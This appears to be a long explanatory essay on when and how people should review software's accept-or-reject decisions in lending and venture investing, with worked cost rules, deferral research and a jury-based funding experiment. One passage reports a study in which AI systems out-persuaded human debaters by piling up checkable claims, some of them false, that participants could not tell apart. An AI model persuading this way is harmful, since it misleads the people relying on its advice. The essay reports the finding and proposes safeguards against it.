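Letting a person override software's accept-or-reject decisions reduces errors only if more than half of the changes are right. Suppose the software is wrong about 10 applications in 100. An evaluator changes the five decisions that look most doubtful and is right about four of them, so the number of errors falls to seven. She then changes another 20 on weaker grounds and is right about five. This corrects five errors but adds 15, so the total rises to 17.

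According to Lu's research page, showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons improved the results when they had rich information about the applicant but made the results worse when information was limited. Lu and Zhang found something similar at a large Asian microloan company in *1 + 1 > 2?*, where people reduced defaults below the software's level only when they had both extensive information and explanations. Evaluators need other facts to check an explanation against, which may be one reason why explanations made no significant difference on average in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected.

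Lu reports that the collaboration reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing risky approvals. ASU News gives no figures for this, so it is unclear whether the gains would cover the evaluators' pay.

### What did the reviewer know that the model did not?

Whether people knew something the model didn't explains much of the difference between the four field studies. The German bankers had only the seven facts the model used, and their changes were about as good as guesses. The Chinese officers could ask about a lawsuit, and some suppliers knew firms that had left almost no public record. In the studies of officers and suppliers, people did best where they had this kind of extra knowledge.

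The evaluators in Lu's experiment are a partial exception. They could spot an error from the explanation provided with the algorithm's recommendation, so they may have added a better reading of the available facts rather than information only they had. They still needed enough information to tell a real inconsistency from a harmless one, and enough restraint to leave most recommendations alone.

A reviewer's advantage can also shrink over time, as the social media example suggests. Applicants' use of language models may weaken it too. Lu's research page describes another experiment, in which 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 microloan applications. When language models had helped with 15% to 30% of the applications, evaluators approved more qualified borrowers and defaults did not rise. When the share reached 60% to 75%, the applications became too similar to reveal much about the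 borrowers. Evaluators put in less effort, and their decisions got worse. Written statements provided soft information partly because people wrote them differently, so a lender may now learn more from a conversation than from a written statement.

### Advice that customers will follow

A person with the final say may be useful even without making the advice more accurate. In the second part of their experiment, Yang and colleagues gave bank customers money to invest in ten of the loans. Each customer made a first decision, received advice and then decided again. The researchers randomly chose whether the advice came from the model alone or from bankers working with the model.

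Each set of advice was right about seven of the ten loans, and the two sets differed on only two recommendations. For each loan, the bankers' advice was the most common answer among those who had judged it, so it was less noisy than one banker's advice normally would be.

Customers followed the bankers' version more closely, especially for riskier loans, which left them better off. A third group received the same advice but was told only that it came from a banker, and followed it about as closely as customers who knew that AI was involved. This suggests that customers were responding to the banker, not to the idea that people and software work well together. A further online experiment linked the effect to emotional trust and found no sign that people thought the advice was more accurate.

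Extra trust helps only when the advice is good, and the bankers' version was wrong about three of the ten loans. A bank could probably gain about as much trust by having a banker sign the model's recommendations without checking them.

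## Which decisions should be delegated and which reviewed?

Reviewers tend to improve automated recommendations when they know something the software doesn't. A firm that reviews every case will therefore waste money on some and make others worse. It should review a case only when

L × (m − h) > c

L is the loss from a wrong decision, m is the probability that the software's decision is wrong, h is the probability that the decision is wrong after a review, and c is the cost of the review, including any delay. The left side is the expected saving from a review, because the review reduces the chance of error by m − h and each error avoided saves L.

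### Three worked cases

| | L | m | h | Expected saving | c | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small business loan | $20,000 | 4% | 3% | $200 | $300 | −$100 |
| Company with a disputed contract | $5 million | 30% | 25% | $250,000 | $40,000 | $210,000 |
| Company in an unfamiliar industry | $5 million | 20% | 22% | −$100,000 | $40,000 | −$140,000 |

The loan review prevents a quarter of the errors but still costs more than it saves. It would be worth its $300 cost only if it brought the error rate below 2.5%.

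The software would be wrong on 30 of every 100 companies with a disputed contract. A lawyer who reads the contracts corrects 9 of those errors but reverses 4 decisions that were right, which leaves 25 errors. In the unfamiliar industry, the partners correct 3 errors per 100 companies and add 5. Each of their reviews costs the fund an average of $100,000 through worse decisions, not counting the time spent on the review.

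Higher stakes increase both the good and the harm a review can do, so they justify a review only if it reduces errors overall. When it does, even a small reduction can be worth paying for. Dividing both sides of the rule by L gives the break-even reduction in the error rate, c ÷ L, which is 1.5 percentage points for the loan and 0.8 points for the two companies. An investor who can't estimate m and h separately may still be able to judge whether reviews of companies like these would prevent one more error than they cause in every 125 cases.

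Delay belongs in c because a rival may take the deal, although waiting can have option value when useful news is due. Since h describes the final decision, it will be close to m if the reviewer approves whatever the software recommends.

### When one kind of mistake costs more

A lender that earns 10 cents per dollar on a good loan and loses 50 cents on a bad one loses $10,000 by approving a bad $20,000 loan. Refusing a good one costs it only $2,000 in lost profit. When the software has approved an application, the expected saving from a review is

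$10,000 × (chance of catching a bad loan) − $2,000 × (chance of refusing a good one)

If 8% of such applicants would default, a reviewer who catches half of them and refuses 5% of the good borrowers saves $400 and gives up $92 per applicant, on average. The net saving of $308 barely covers a $300 review. If she refuses 10% of the good borrowers, the net saving drops to $216, which is less than the review costs, and the lender should leave the decision to the software.

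Even a reviewer who never made a mistake shouldn't check every case. If each review costs $300, she should check an approval only if the chance of default is above 3%, and a refusal only if the chance that the applicant would repay is above 15%.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) derives thresholds like these for a model that predicts when the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. In its scenario, a missed dangerous day carries 100 times the loss of a review, and a false alarm carries three times the loss of a review. If the reviewer is always right, a "safe" prediction needs checking when its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%, and a "dangerous" prediction needs checking only when that chance exceeds 33%.

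A venture fund usually loses more by turning down a good company than by backing a bad one. A $1 million investment in a company that fails loses $1 million, but a fund that passes up the chance to invest the same amount in a company that would return 50 times the money forgoes $49 million in profit. The fund's most valuable reviews may therefore be of companies the software rejected.

Suppose the software turns down 1,000 companies, one of which would return 50 times the money invested and the rest nothing. Reviewing them all at $2,000 each costs $2 million. The partners invest $1 million in each company they back. If they have an even chance of spotting the exceptional company and wrongly back 10 others, the expected gain is $24.5 million − $10 million − $2 million = $12.5 million. If they wrongly back 25 others, they can expect to lose $2.5 million.

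### Chow's rejection rule

Since the 1950s, engineers have studied when a machine should decline to decide. *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (Chow, 1957) describes a machine that reads printed characters and can reject a smudged one instead of guessing. The design minimises either the expected loss from the machine's decisions or its error rate for a given share of rejections.

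Under Chow's rule, the machine declines to answer when the probability of the most likely answer is below a threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for yes-or-no decisions. If declining costs 20% as much as an error, the machine answers yes when the probability of yes is above 80%, no when it is below 20%, and declines to answer in between.

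*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes how the error rate and the rejection rate depend on each other. Engineers can use this relationship to calculate the error rate from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold, without checking the answers. This works only if the machine's probabilities are correct.

Chow's rule gives each rejection a fixed cost, which makes it a special case of the delegation rule. If reviewers have the same error rate h on every case, the delegation rule becomes

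review when m > h + c ÷ L

If reviewers never make mistakes, the threshold for the $20,000 loan is 1.5%, so the lender should review the loan when the software's error rate is 4%. If reviewers are wrong 3% of the time, the threshold rises to 4.5%, and the lender should leave the same loan to the software.

### What if the reviewer finds the same cases difficult?

A fixed h is unrealistic, because people are better at some cases than others. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of software that detects skin cancer but is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment, and reports high uncertainty for them. Under Chow's rule, it would pass those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the software should decide despite its uncertainty. Similarly, a fund shouldn't send biotechnology companies to its partners merely because the software's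 scores for them are uncertain.

Madras and colleagues call their alternative *learning to defer*. Developers train the software on people's past decisions as well as on outcomes, so it learns which cases people judge better than it does. Madras and colleagues prove that the older approach is equivalent to this one when the person's expected loss is the same on every case.

In their experiments, deferral also reduced unfair treatment. If a loan officer is biased against some group, software that takes this into account sends her fewer applications from that group. But the researchers simulated the human decision-makers, because good records of real decisions were hard to find.

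Mozannar and Sontag later put the method on firmer mathematical ground. As Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, restate it, training aims to minimise the average over all cases of

(1 − r) × (software's error) + r × (person's error)

Here r is 1 if the software passes the case to a person and 0 if the software decides, and each error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The best rule is to pass a case to the person when the person is at least as likely as the software to be right. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) adds a penalty for deferring, so the software defers only when its expected loss exceeds the person's by more than that penalty. This is the delegation rule with L set to 1.

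A large lender may have enough records to learn such a rule, but a venture fund with 30 completed investments doesn't and will have to estimate h from what its reviewers can find out.

### When there are too few hours

*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) examines which cases to automate and how to divide a fixed amount of human effort among the rest. The researchers tested this on photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to diagnose diabetic eye disease. For each photograph, software estimated its own chance of error and a doctor's. The software handled the photographs on which its estimated chance of error was lowest relative to a doctor's, and the doctors' effort went to the rest.

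| Who made the diagnosis | Approximate error rate |
|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 5.5% |
| Software alone | 4% |
| Software and doctors, divided by case | 3.5% |

A single doctor was more reliable than the software on only about 5% of the photographs. But automating the easy ones let several doctors judge each remaining photograph, and averaging their answers reduced the noise.

The software made no errors on the 44% of photographs that it ranked as safest to automate. Ranking the photographs only by the software's own uncertainty gave an error-free group of 35%. Raghu and colleagues argue that such cases are worth automating even if the firm considers a machine's mistake much worse than a person's. For their evaluation, several doctors had graded each photograph and then agreed on a diagnosis, an advantage that investors lack.

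A fund can divide its reviewers' hours in a similar way. The table shows five possible reviews for a team with 40 hours left this month. Salaries are fixed, so when the team spends an hour on a review, the fund gives up only the other work the team could have done in that hour.

| Company | L | m | h | Expected saving | Hours | Saving per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $5 million | 30% | 25% | $250,000 | 40 | $6,250 |
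| Logistics firm | $2 million | 20% | 13% | $140,000 | 20 | $7,000 |
| Clinic chain | $1 million | 40% | 26% | $140,000 | 20 | $7,000 |
| Games studio | $1 million | 45% | 44% | $10,000 | 10 | $1,000 |
| Biotechnology firm | $5 million | 20% | 22% | −$100,000 | 40 | −$2,500 |

The team should review the logistics firm and the clinic chain, which together save $280,000. It would pick the insurer or the biotechnology firm if it chose by size, and would start with the games studio if it chose by the software's uncertainty. Another 40 hours would be worth $250,000 because the team could then review the insurer too, so the fund could pay up to that amount for extra help. Yu and colleagues prove that if a firm starts with the reviews that have the largest expected savings, each additional review is worth no more than the one before it.

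Capacity also matters when reviewers have different skills. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) tested a system that divided fraud alerts between software and nine simulated analysts, each with a daily limit. The system estimated each analyst's chance of error on each alert, then chose the assignments with the lowest total cost. It reduced the cost of mistakes by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods.

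Alves and colleagues also warn against training software only on the cases it is likely to decide itself rather than pass to a reviewer. If reviewers are unavailable, the software also has to decide the cases it is least prepared for.

### Cases that look alike to one side

Learning to defer is harder when a person's advantage comes from private knowledge. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that a deferral rule without that knowledge can't reliably find the cases where the person is better.

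Suppose 100 companies have identical files, and a partner knows the founders of 20 of them. The software is wrong about 25 companies, including 5 of those 20. The partner would be wrong about only 1 of the 20, but about 28 of the other 80. Because she would make more errors overall, a rule based only on the files would send her none of the companies. If she could claim the 20 she knows, the team would make four fewer errors than the software alone. A fund should therefore let partners request cases as well as receive them. It should also require a written reason for each request, since people often see exceptions that aren't there.

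*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies the reverse arrangement, in which a person chooses which cases to hand over and nobody reviews the software's decisions. Its numerical example fits a fund deciding how much to offer for companies. Each cell gives the right offer in millions of dollars, and all 16 combinations are equally likely.

| | Data pattern 1 | Data pattern 2 | Data pattern 3 | Data pattern 4 |
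|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Manufacturer | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Pharmacy chain | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Software firm | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The partner can identify the row and the software can identify the column, but neither can identify both. The right offer for a pharmacy chain is $40 million in every column, so the partner should handle those deals herself and delegate the others.

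If developers train the software on every company, its best offers are the column averages: $14 million, $12 million, $40 million and $10 million. The pharmacy chains make three of these far too high for the other companies. If developers leave the pharmacy chains out of the training data, the offers become about $5.3 million, $2.7 million, $40 million and $0. The team's mean squared error falls from 54.5 to 5.3, but the software's own error across all 16 combinations rises from 202 to about 268.

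A fund that buys the model with the best overall test score may therefore get one that works less well with its staff. The specialised model has the weakness Alves and colleagues describe, because its offers for pharmacy chains would be very poor if the partner left.

Greenwood and colleagues prove that finding the best division of cases between people and software is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large problem quickly. Developers can instead retrain the software repeatedly on the cases people hand over. In simulations, this often worked quite well but didn't always find the best division.

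### How much is context worth?

Many people prefer a human evaluator because they can explain their unusual circumstances to her. Iakovlev and Liang (2024), in *The Value of Context*, study how much this can help an applicant. In the model, software uses the same list of facts about everyone, while a human evaluator learns fewer facts but can learn different ones about each applicant. The *value of context* is how much an applicant would gain if the evaluator learned the extra facts most favorable to that applicant.

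They prove that the expected value of context shrinks towards zero as the number of facts grows, provided nobody knows in advance what the extra facts imply. Suppose 20 yes-or-no facts describe a company, and a partner learns two of them. The other 18 can still combine in 262,144 ways. Her forecast is the average result across all those combinations, and an average over so many hardly changes, whichever two facts she learns. A longer list also gives her more pairs to choose from, but that effect is weaker.

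Applicants who want an accurate evaluation should then prefer the software. This can hold with as few as 14 facts if the person learns 10% of them and the software has 90%. An applicant who mainly fears a very bad rating may still prefer the person, whose forecast will usually stay closer to the average. Investors generally want accuracy, so they have less reason to prefer the person.

The result can fail if only a few facts matter and a conversation can cover them all, or if someone already knows what a fact implies, as with Meehl's broken leg. Iakovlev and Liang also leave out the possibility that the person can get information the software can't, which was the Chinese loan officers' main advantage.

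Investors should give a reviewer a specific question, such as "Who started this lawsuit, and why?", whose answer would change the decision in a known direction. An open-ended chat with the founder might turn up interesting facts that nobody knows how to weigh.

### Where the rule fails

The hardest number to estimate is usually h, because of selective labels, a problem that *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) also describes in fraud detection. A partial solution is to compare reviewers and software that refuse the same share of similar applications. Whichever has the lower default rate among its approved loans is choosing better.

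Reviewers' accuracy can also change during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading breast scans. The share of healthy cases the radiologists correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. If h rose from 25% to 30% for the company with the disputed contract, the $250,000 saving would disappear. Mou and colleagues built a system that adjusts to a reviewer's recent record, and it improved accuracy in simulations. A venture fund can't copy this system directly, because it takes years to find out whether an investment decision was right, but it can limit the number of reviews per day.

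An overconfident score can hide the cases that most need a review. Suppose a wrong decision would cost $500,000, a review costs $10,000, and reviewers have an error rate of 5%. If the software reports a 2% chance of error, nobody reviews the case. If the true chance is 8%, a review would have reduced the expected loss by $15,000, for a net saving of $5,000. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities are wrong, and proposes separate thresholds for different kinds of case.

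More elaborate risk estimates don't necessarily solve this. Yu and colleagues trained a second model to predict when their river model would be wrong. It ranked errors slightly better than the river model's own confidence did, but using it led to a loss of 0.567 review-equivalents a day, compared with 0.416 for Chow's rule. The second model had to identify risks as small as 1% after training on 1,195 days with an error rate of about 8%, and it sent too many days to review. A fund with a fixed number of review hours and stakes of similar size can partly avoid the problem, because it only has to rank the cases.

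A model's confidence is especially misleading for new kinds of cases. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes *ambiguity*, where a case lies between two answers, from *novelty*, where the training data contains little like it. A company unlike any in that data may get a confident score because the model extends an old pattern too far.

*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called conformal prediction that separates ambiguous cases from novel ones. For a loan, it measures how unusual the applicant would look among past borrowers if she repaid, and how unusual if she defaulted. The case is ambiguous if neither outcome would look unusual, and novel if both would. The method's guaranteed error rates assume that new cases come from the same population as past ones, which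 is no longer true after a regime change.

A novelty check can also overwhelm the reviewers. Yu and colleagues added one to their model that flagged any day whose measurements were unlike the training data. When they applied the model to ten other river stations, the check flagged every day. Reviewing everything was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations, but only if reviewers were perfect and had unlimited time. In a financial crisis, a lender's check might flag almost every application at once. The lender needs a plan for this, such as making smaller loans or temporarily halting the riskiest ones.

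Expected savings are also a poor guide when a loss could end the business. A fund that makes 100 decisions, each with a 0.1% chance of wiping it out, has about a 9.5% chance of failing. Reviews that halve the risk of each decision still leave a 4.9% chance. The fund can't rule out a risk this small from a clean record, since even 300 cases without an error are consistent with a true error rate of up to about 1%. Limiting the size of each investment protects the fund better than review, because the limit works even when the reviewer is wrong.

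Finally, errors can be correlated. A reviewer who reads the same pitch deck as the software may believe the same false claim, so h will be close to m even if she is careful. One flaw can also affect thousands of decisions that are each too small to qualify for review. For example, suppose a lender uses one model for 100,000 loans of $7,100 each, and there is a 10% chance that a hidden flaw causes an extra 2% of the loans to default, at a loss of 50 cents per dollar. The flaw would cost $7.1 million. If checking 500 loans at $300 each halves the chance that the flaw goes unnoticed, the lender spends $150,000 to save an expected $355,000.

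### A procedure for investors with few past outcomes

An investor with few results can't estimate m and h precisely, but can still use the rule:

1. **Set the costs.** Write down what it costs to back a failure, to miss a success and to carry out a review.
2. **Calculate the break-even improvement, c ÷ L.** A $20,000 review of a $2 million investment must reduce the chance of error by at least one percentage point.
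3. **Name what the reviewer could find out.** If nobody can name a fact, a source or a relevant skill that the software lacks, assume that h equals m and skip the review.
4. **Check the triggers in the table below**, whatever the score.
5. **Rank the remaining cases by expected saving per hour.** Rough guesses are enough to separate the best uses of time from the worst. Keep perhaps a tenth of the hours for cases picked at random, including ones the software turned down.
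6. **Record the software's recommendation, the reviewer's decision and her reason** before anyone knows the result.

The thresholds in the table are starting points, and each fund should choose its own.

| Trigger | Example threshold | If a reviewer can learn more | If nobody can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | The possible loss exceeds 2% of the fund's capital | Review before investing | Reduce the stake |
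| Irreversibility | The fund couldn't sell within a year | Review before signing | Invest in stages |
| Novelty | The fund has fewer than 20 similar past cases, or a key fact is missing | Ask someone who knows the field | Make a small investment or decline |

The last column is needed because a trigger identifies a dangerous decision but does not show that a person would decide better. Sending the biotechnology firm to partners who know nothing about biotechnology would satisfy a policy of reviewing every large investment, but it would cost the fund money.

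A $1 million stake in the dental software company would cost $15,000 to review, so the break-even improvement is 1.5 percentage points. The irreversibility trigger applies because the fund couldn't sell the stake within a year. The file shows an unexplained lawsuit, and a partner could phone both brothers-in-law to ask about it. That question is specific and has a known effect on the decision, so the review is probably worthwhile. If the lawsuit were already explained and nobody could name anything else to check, the fund could invest $300,000 now and negotiate a right to add more later.

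The fund will need years of records to tell whether reviews work. If reviewers correct 9 decisions in 100 and change 4 correct ones to wrong ones, as with the disputed contracts, the fund would need about 200 reviewed cases with known outcomes before the improvement was two standard errors above zero. That would take ten years at 20 reviews a year. The fund can check much sooner whether the facts its reviewers wrote down were true, and stop paying for the kinds of review that rarely produce true ones.

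## How can human review be organised so that it catches errors?

Choosing the right cases to review will not catch errors if the reviewer approves whatever the software recommends. A firm can influence whether she does by deciding when she sees the score, what she has to write down, how many files she gets and what she is paid for. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on short tasks rather than investments, so it is more reliable on the direction of an effect than on its size.

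### Judging before seeing the score

If a loan officer opens a file and sees "approve, 3% risk", she may start from that figure and look for reasons to agree with it. The lender can prevent this by having her record a provisional decision before the score appears.

*Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of clinical imaging, found that people relied less on wrong advice when they made a provisional judgment first. It also cites an earlier experiment in which the same step improved overall accuracy only slightly. One likely reason is that people who have already made a judgment also reject more good advice. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports that experts who decide first are less likely to use the software's advice, even when the software is more accurate than they are.

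Suppose that an officer who records her view first catches an extra 20% of the software's errors but also overturns an extra 2% of its correct recommendations. If the software is wrong about 50 of 1,000 applications, she corrects 10 more errors and introduces 19 new ones. If it is wrong about 200, she corrects 40 more and introduces 16. Recording her view first is therefore most useful for the kinds of case that the software often gets wrong.

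Even people who decide first may give the software a lot of weight. In an experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants made a forecast, saw a recommendation from a company's AI and then made a final forecast. On average they gave the recommendation a weight of 0.65, although that figure is imprecise. With that weight, an analyst who valued a company at $10 million and then saw an AI estimate of $20 million would finish at $16.5 million. A fund can instead keep her first figure and combine it with the AI's using a fixed formula.

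Recording a reviewer's confidence also helps. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 disagreements between an AI and 27 people. People switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they had been least confident, and 35.9% when they had been most confident. A firm should therefore check whether a reviewer's confident disagreements are right more often than her hesitant ones.

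### Explanations and persuasive memos

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations mainly made people agree more with the model, although firms show reviewers the model's reasons to help them spot bad ones. Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

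The form of an explanation may affect whether reviewers catch errors. In an experiment on tutoring decisions, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that written reasoning increased people's reliance on wrong suggestions, while highlighting parts of the text had no clear effect. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking their accuracy or logic. Prompting reviewers to think about the explanation may help. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on predicting diabetes in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced overreliance and improved accuracy.

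A language-model agent can write a long, well-argued memo for every company, including the bad ones. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people argued about British policy issues with online participants. The AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did. Its lead over debaters with extra coaching disappeared when the researchers limited it to human message length and speed.

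The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the restricted version. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. Investment reviewers know more about their subject and can look things up, so they may be harder to persuade. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI still led human persuaders by 5.4 points among participants who knew the issue fairly well.

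A fund can limit each memo to 12 claims, each with a link to its source. A reviewer with time for 12 checks can then check every claim, but she could check only about a third of the claims in a memo with 37. The fund can also have a second agent write a case against the investment, at the same length as the memo.

### Written grounds, caseloads and pay

If a firm requires written grounds for every override, it can more easily tell a real broken leg (a decisive fact that the model lacks) from an imaginary one. Somebody can check a reason such as "The debts paid for a renovation, and I have seen the final invoice", but not "The owner impressed me". The evidence for requiring written grounds is indirect. Officers in the study by Chen and colleagues did better on loans with long comments, but they may have known more about those borrowers.

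If officers must write an explanation only when they override a recommendation, agreement becomes the easier choice. An officer who is behind on her work can save ten minutes by accepting the recommendation. The lender can reduce this temptation by also requiring a sentence on which fact she checked each time she accepts one.

Reviewers may also worry about how their use of software looks to a manager. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) treats such concerns as an obstacle to using AI, and tests them by varying whether an evaluator could see how much workers relied on the AI's recommendations. Reviewers may override the software unnecessarily if their manager praises independence, or never override it if the manager praises agreement.

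Caseload limits address fatigue, which Chen and colleagues linked to worse decisions at busy times. An officer with six hours a day for reviews can spend 20 minutes on each of 18 files. If the software sends her 60, she has six minutes for each, too little for a phone call. The lender should send her fewer files or hire more officers, though hiring takes time, as car lenders found in the pandemic.

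More time helps a reviewer only if she uses it to find something out. The *deepfunding jury analysis* (2025), which examined expert comparisons of software projects, found little sign that longer thinking led to better judgments, though it measured thinking time only roughly, by the gaps between votes.

Paying an officer by the number of loans she approves can undo all of these measures. But paying her for a low default rate can reward her for refusing loans even when the lender gains nothing from it. Suppose she approves 100 loans of $20,000 and 8 default. Refusing the 30 most doubtful applicants, 5 of whom would default, would reduce her default rate from 8% to 4.3%. If the lender gains 10 cents per dollar on a good loan and loses 50 cents per dollar on a default, as in the earlier example, it would save $50,000 on the 5 defaults and give up $50,000 on the 25 good borrowers.

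A better bonus for a reviewer would depend on how much profit her changes add to the software's decisions. A venture fund can't calculate that bonus for years, so it may have to reward accurate reports instead.

### How to measure a reviewer

How often an officer agrees with the software doesn't show whether she judges well, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) warns. Suppose two officers each review 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong.

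| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 20 | 10 |
| Right recommendations overturned | 10 | 20 |
| Errors remaining | 40 | 60 |

Both officers agree with the software 97% of the time, but Officer A reduces the error rate from 5% to 4%, while Officer B raises it from 5% to 6%.

If the officers recorded their views before seeing the score, the lender can also learn why the review missed errors. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) measures how often people switch to the AI's answer and how often they keep a correct answer when the AI is wrong. An officer who was right at first and then adopted the AI's wrong answer needs more support in disagreeing, while one who never noticed the problem needs better information or training.

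To fill in the table, the lender has to know what would have happened under both the software's decision and the officer's. Chen and colleagues could only estimate this. A lender can avoid much of the guesswork by sending a random half of the cases that qualify for review to officers and letting the software decide the rest. The lender then compares the results of the two groups, including the cost of the reviews.

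### How many cases does the test need?

Suppose the software's error rate is 5% and review reduces it to 4%. The number of cases needed in each group is roughly

7.85 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ (0.05 − 0.04)² ≈ 6,700

The 7.85 comes from two common standards, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one when none exists. The lender therefore needs about 13,500 cases with known outcomes.

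Upstart's platform makes that many loans in a little over two days, although the lenders must then wait to see who repays. The Chinese lender in Liu's study, which makes about 14,000 loans a year, would need about a year. A venture fund that makes 20 investments a year would need more than 670 years. Even a fund that considered 200 companies a year, and could learn what happened to all of them, would need 67 years.

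A firm needs fewer cases if it studies disagreements. Two-thirds of Officer A's overrides were right, and about 70 overrides with known outcomes, drawn from about 2,300 reviewed cases, would usually be enough to show that she does better than chance. But the lender learns the outcome only when it makes the loan. If it settles disagreements by lottery, it makes about half of the disputed loans, so it needs about 4,600 reviewed cases. A venture fund that reviews 200 companies a year would still need 23 years to reach that number, and few funds would be willing to choose investments at random.

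A fund can test its reviewers' attention by taking 50 old files, planting a mistake in each, such as a memo that describes an expired contract as current, and mixing them in with new files. If the reviewers find 30 of the mistakes, their detection rate is 60%, with a standard error of about seven percentage points. This test doesn't measure whether they can pick good companies, but a reviewer who misses an expired contract is unlikely to catch the software's subtler mistakes.

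### Checking the rejections

Because of selective labels, wrongful refusals normally leave no record. A lender can create one by approving a few refused applicants at random.

Suppose the lender refuses 10,000 people a year and lends $2,000 each to 100 of them. If 30 default, the experiment loses $16,000 at the same profit margins as before. That default rate is well above the break-even rate of one in six, which suggests that the refusals were right on average. If only 8 default, the cut-off is probably too strict. The lender will learn most from applicants who scored just below the cut-off, since it is most likely to find good borrowers there.

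Randomly backing rejected startups would be expensive for a venture fund. The fund can instead keep a list of every company it turned down, with the score and the reason, and look the companies up in public records after one, three and five years. Lyonnet and Stern used this kind of record to find many of the companies that French investors had missed. The list should include companies that the software rejected before any partner saw them, because nobody at the fund would otherwise remember them.

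### A jury that chooses the model

People can carefully judge a small sample of cases and use those judgments to choose the software that decides the rest, instead of correcting individual decisions. *distilled human judgment reifying ai alignment*, a post by an employee of the Ethereum Foundation, compares this to a teacher who can grade only 100 of 1,000 assignments and leaves the rest to models. The Deep Funding experiment uses this method to divide money among open-source software projects that support Ethereum, a blockchain network.

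Expert jurors compare two projects at a time and say which is more valuable to Ethereum, and how many times more valuable it is. A formula then finds the weights that best fit all the answers. If jurors say that A is worth four times as much as B, and B twice as much as C, the weights are 8, 2 and 1, so A gets 73% of the money, B 18% and C 9%. Competing models produce weights for every project, and the organisers score the models against the jury's comparisons, some of which are kept secret.

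In a trial in late 2025, jurors made about 700 comparisons among 45 projects. Developers entered 30 models, and the winning model's weights set each project's share of the money, according to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*. Gitcoin's *deep funding visual guide* lists $170,000 for the projects and $80,000 in prizes for the developers. For the next round, the operators planned to divide $350,000 among 98 projects using a prediction market, in which traders bet on what the jury would say.

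The trial showed that a small jury can direct a much larger set of decisions. Jurors took a median of 2.8 minutes per comparison for the main projects. At that rate, 700 comparisons would take about 33 hours, which a fund's partners could share. The trial showed less clearly that the money went to the right projects.

Jurors often disagreed, especially about similar projects. In the *deepfunding jury analysis*, which covers 611 judgments by 51 jurors, two people judging the same pair agreed 89% of the time when the projects were diverse, but only 63% when they were similar. If every juror has the same chance of picking the better of two similar projects, 63% agreement implies that the chance is about 75%, so even a perfect model would match only about three-quarters of their choices on such pairs. With roughly 220 secret comparisons, as in the trial, its match rate would have a standard error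 of about three percentage points, so a slightly worse model could easily win.

Jurors also exaggerated the differences between projects. *Lessons from Building Verdict*, by the developer of the jury's newer app, reports that they typically rated one project five times as valuable as another, while the weights that best fitted all their answers implied a ratio of only 1.8. One juror rated the programming language Solidity 999 times as valuable as Remix, another project. After the formula reconciled this with the other answers, Solidity received about 25% of the funding, and the app gave the juror no way to see that this would happen.

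The newer app shows jurors AI-written summaries and recommendations. It also fills in suggested weights when maintainers divide credit among the components their own software uses. Maintainers found this much easier than starting from nothing, and corrected perhaps four to seven entries in a long list.

The suggestions make it harder to tell whether the jury's answers reflect the jurors' judgment or the AI's. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, Anas reasoned that most jurors would change only a few numbers, so he based his predictions mainly on the AI's suggested weights. In another contestant's model, the AI's ranking accounted for 60% of the inputs' total importance. The AI may have been right, or the jurors may have deferred to it. The organisers could find out which by giving a random tenth of maintainers a list without weights.

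A model can also win by predicting the jury without knowing anything about the projects. One entry in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* found the 45 scores that best fitted 374 jury comparisons. The *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* reports on a related contest, in which 11 models predicted how a funding round would divide $1.5 million. The best had an error of 0.016, compared with about 0.04 for guessing. This is good evidence that models can predict what funders will do, but it doesn't show that the funders chose well.

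A participant points out in notes titled *Deep Funding* that nobody can test the final weights, and that the choice of formula strongly affects them. In the pilot, one project received 30%, which jurors considered unreasonable. Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, who helped design the prediction market, also write in *Deep Funding* that they expect a small jury's estimates to be noisy and possibly biased.

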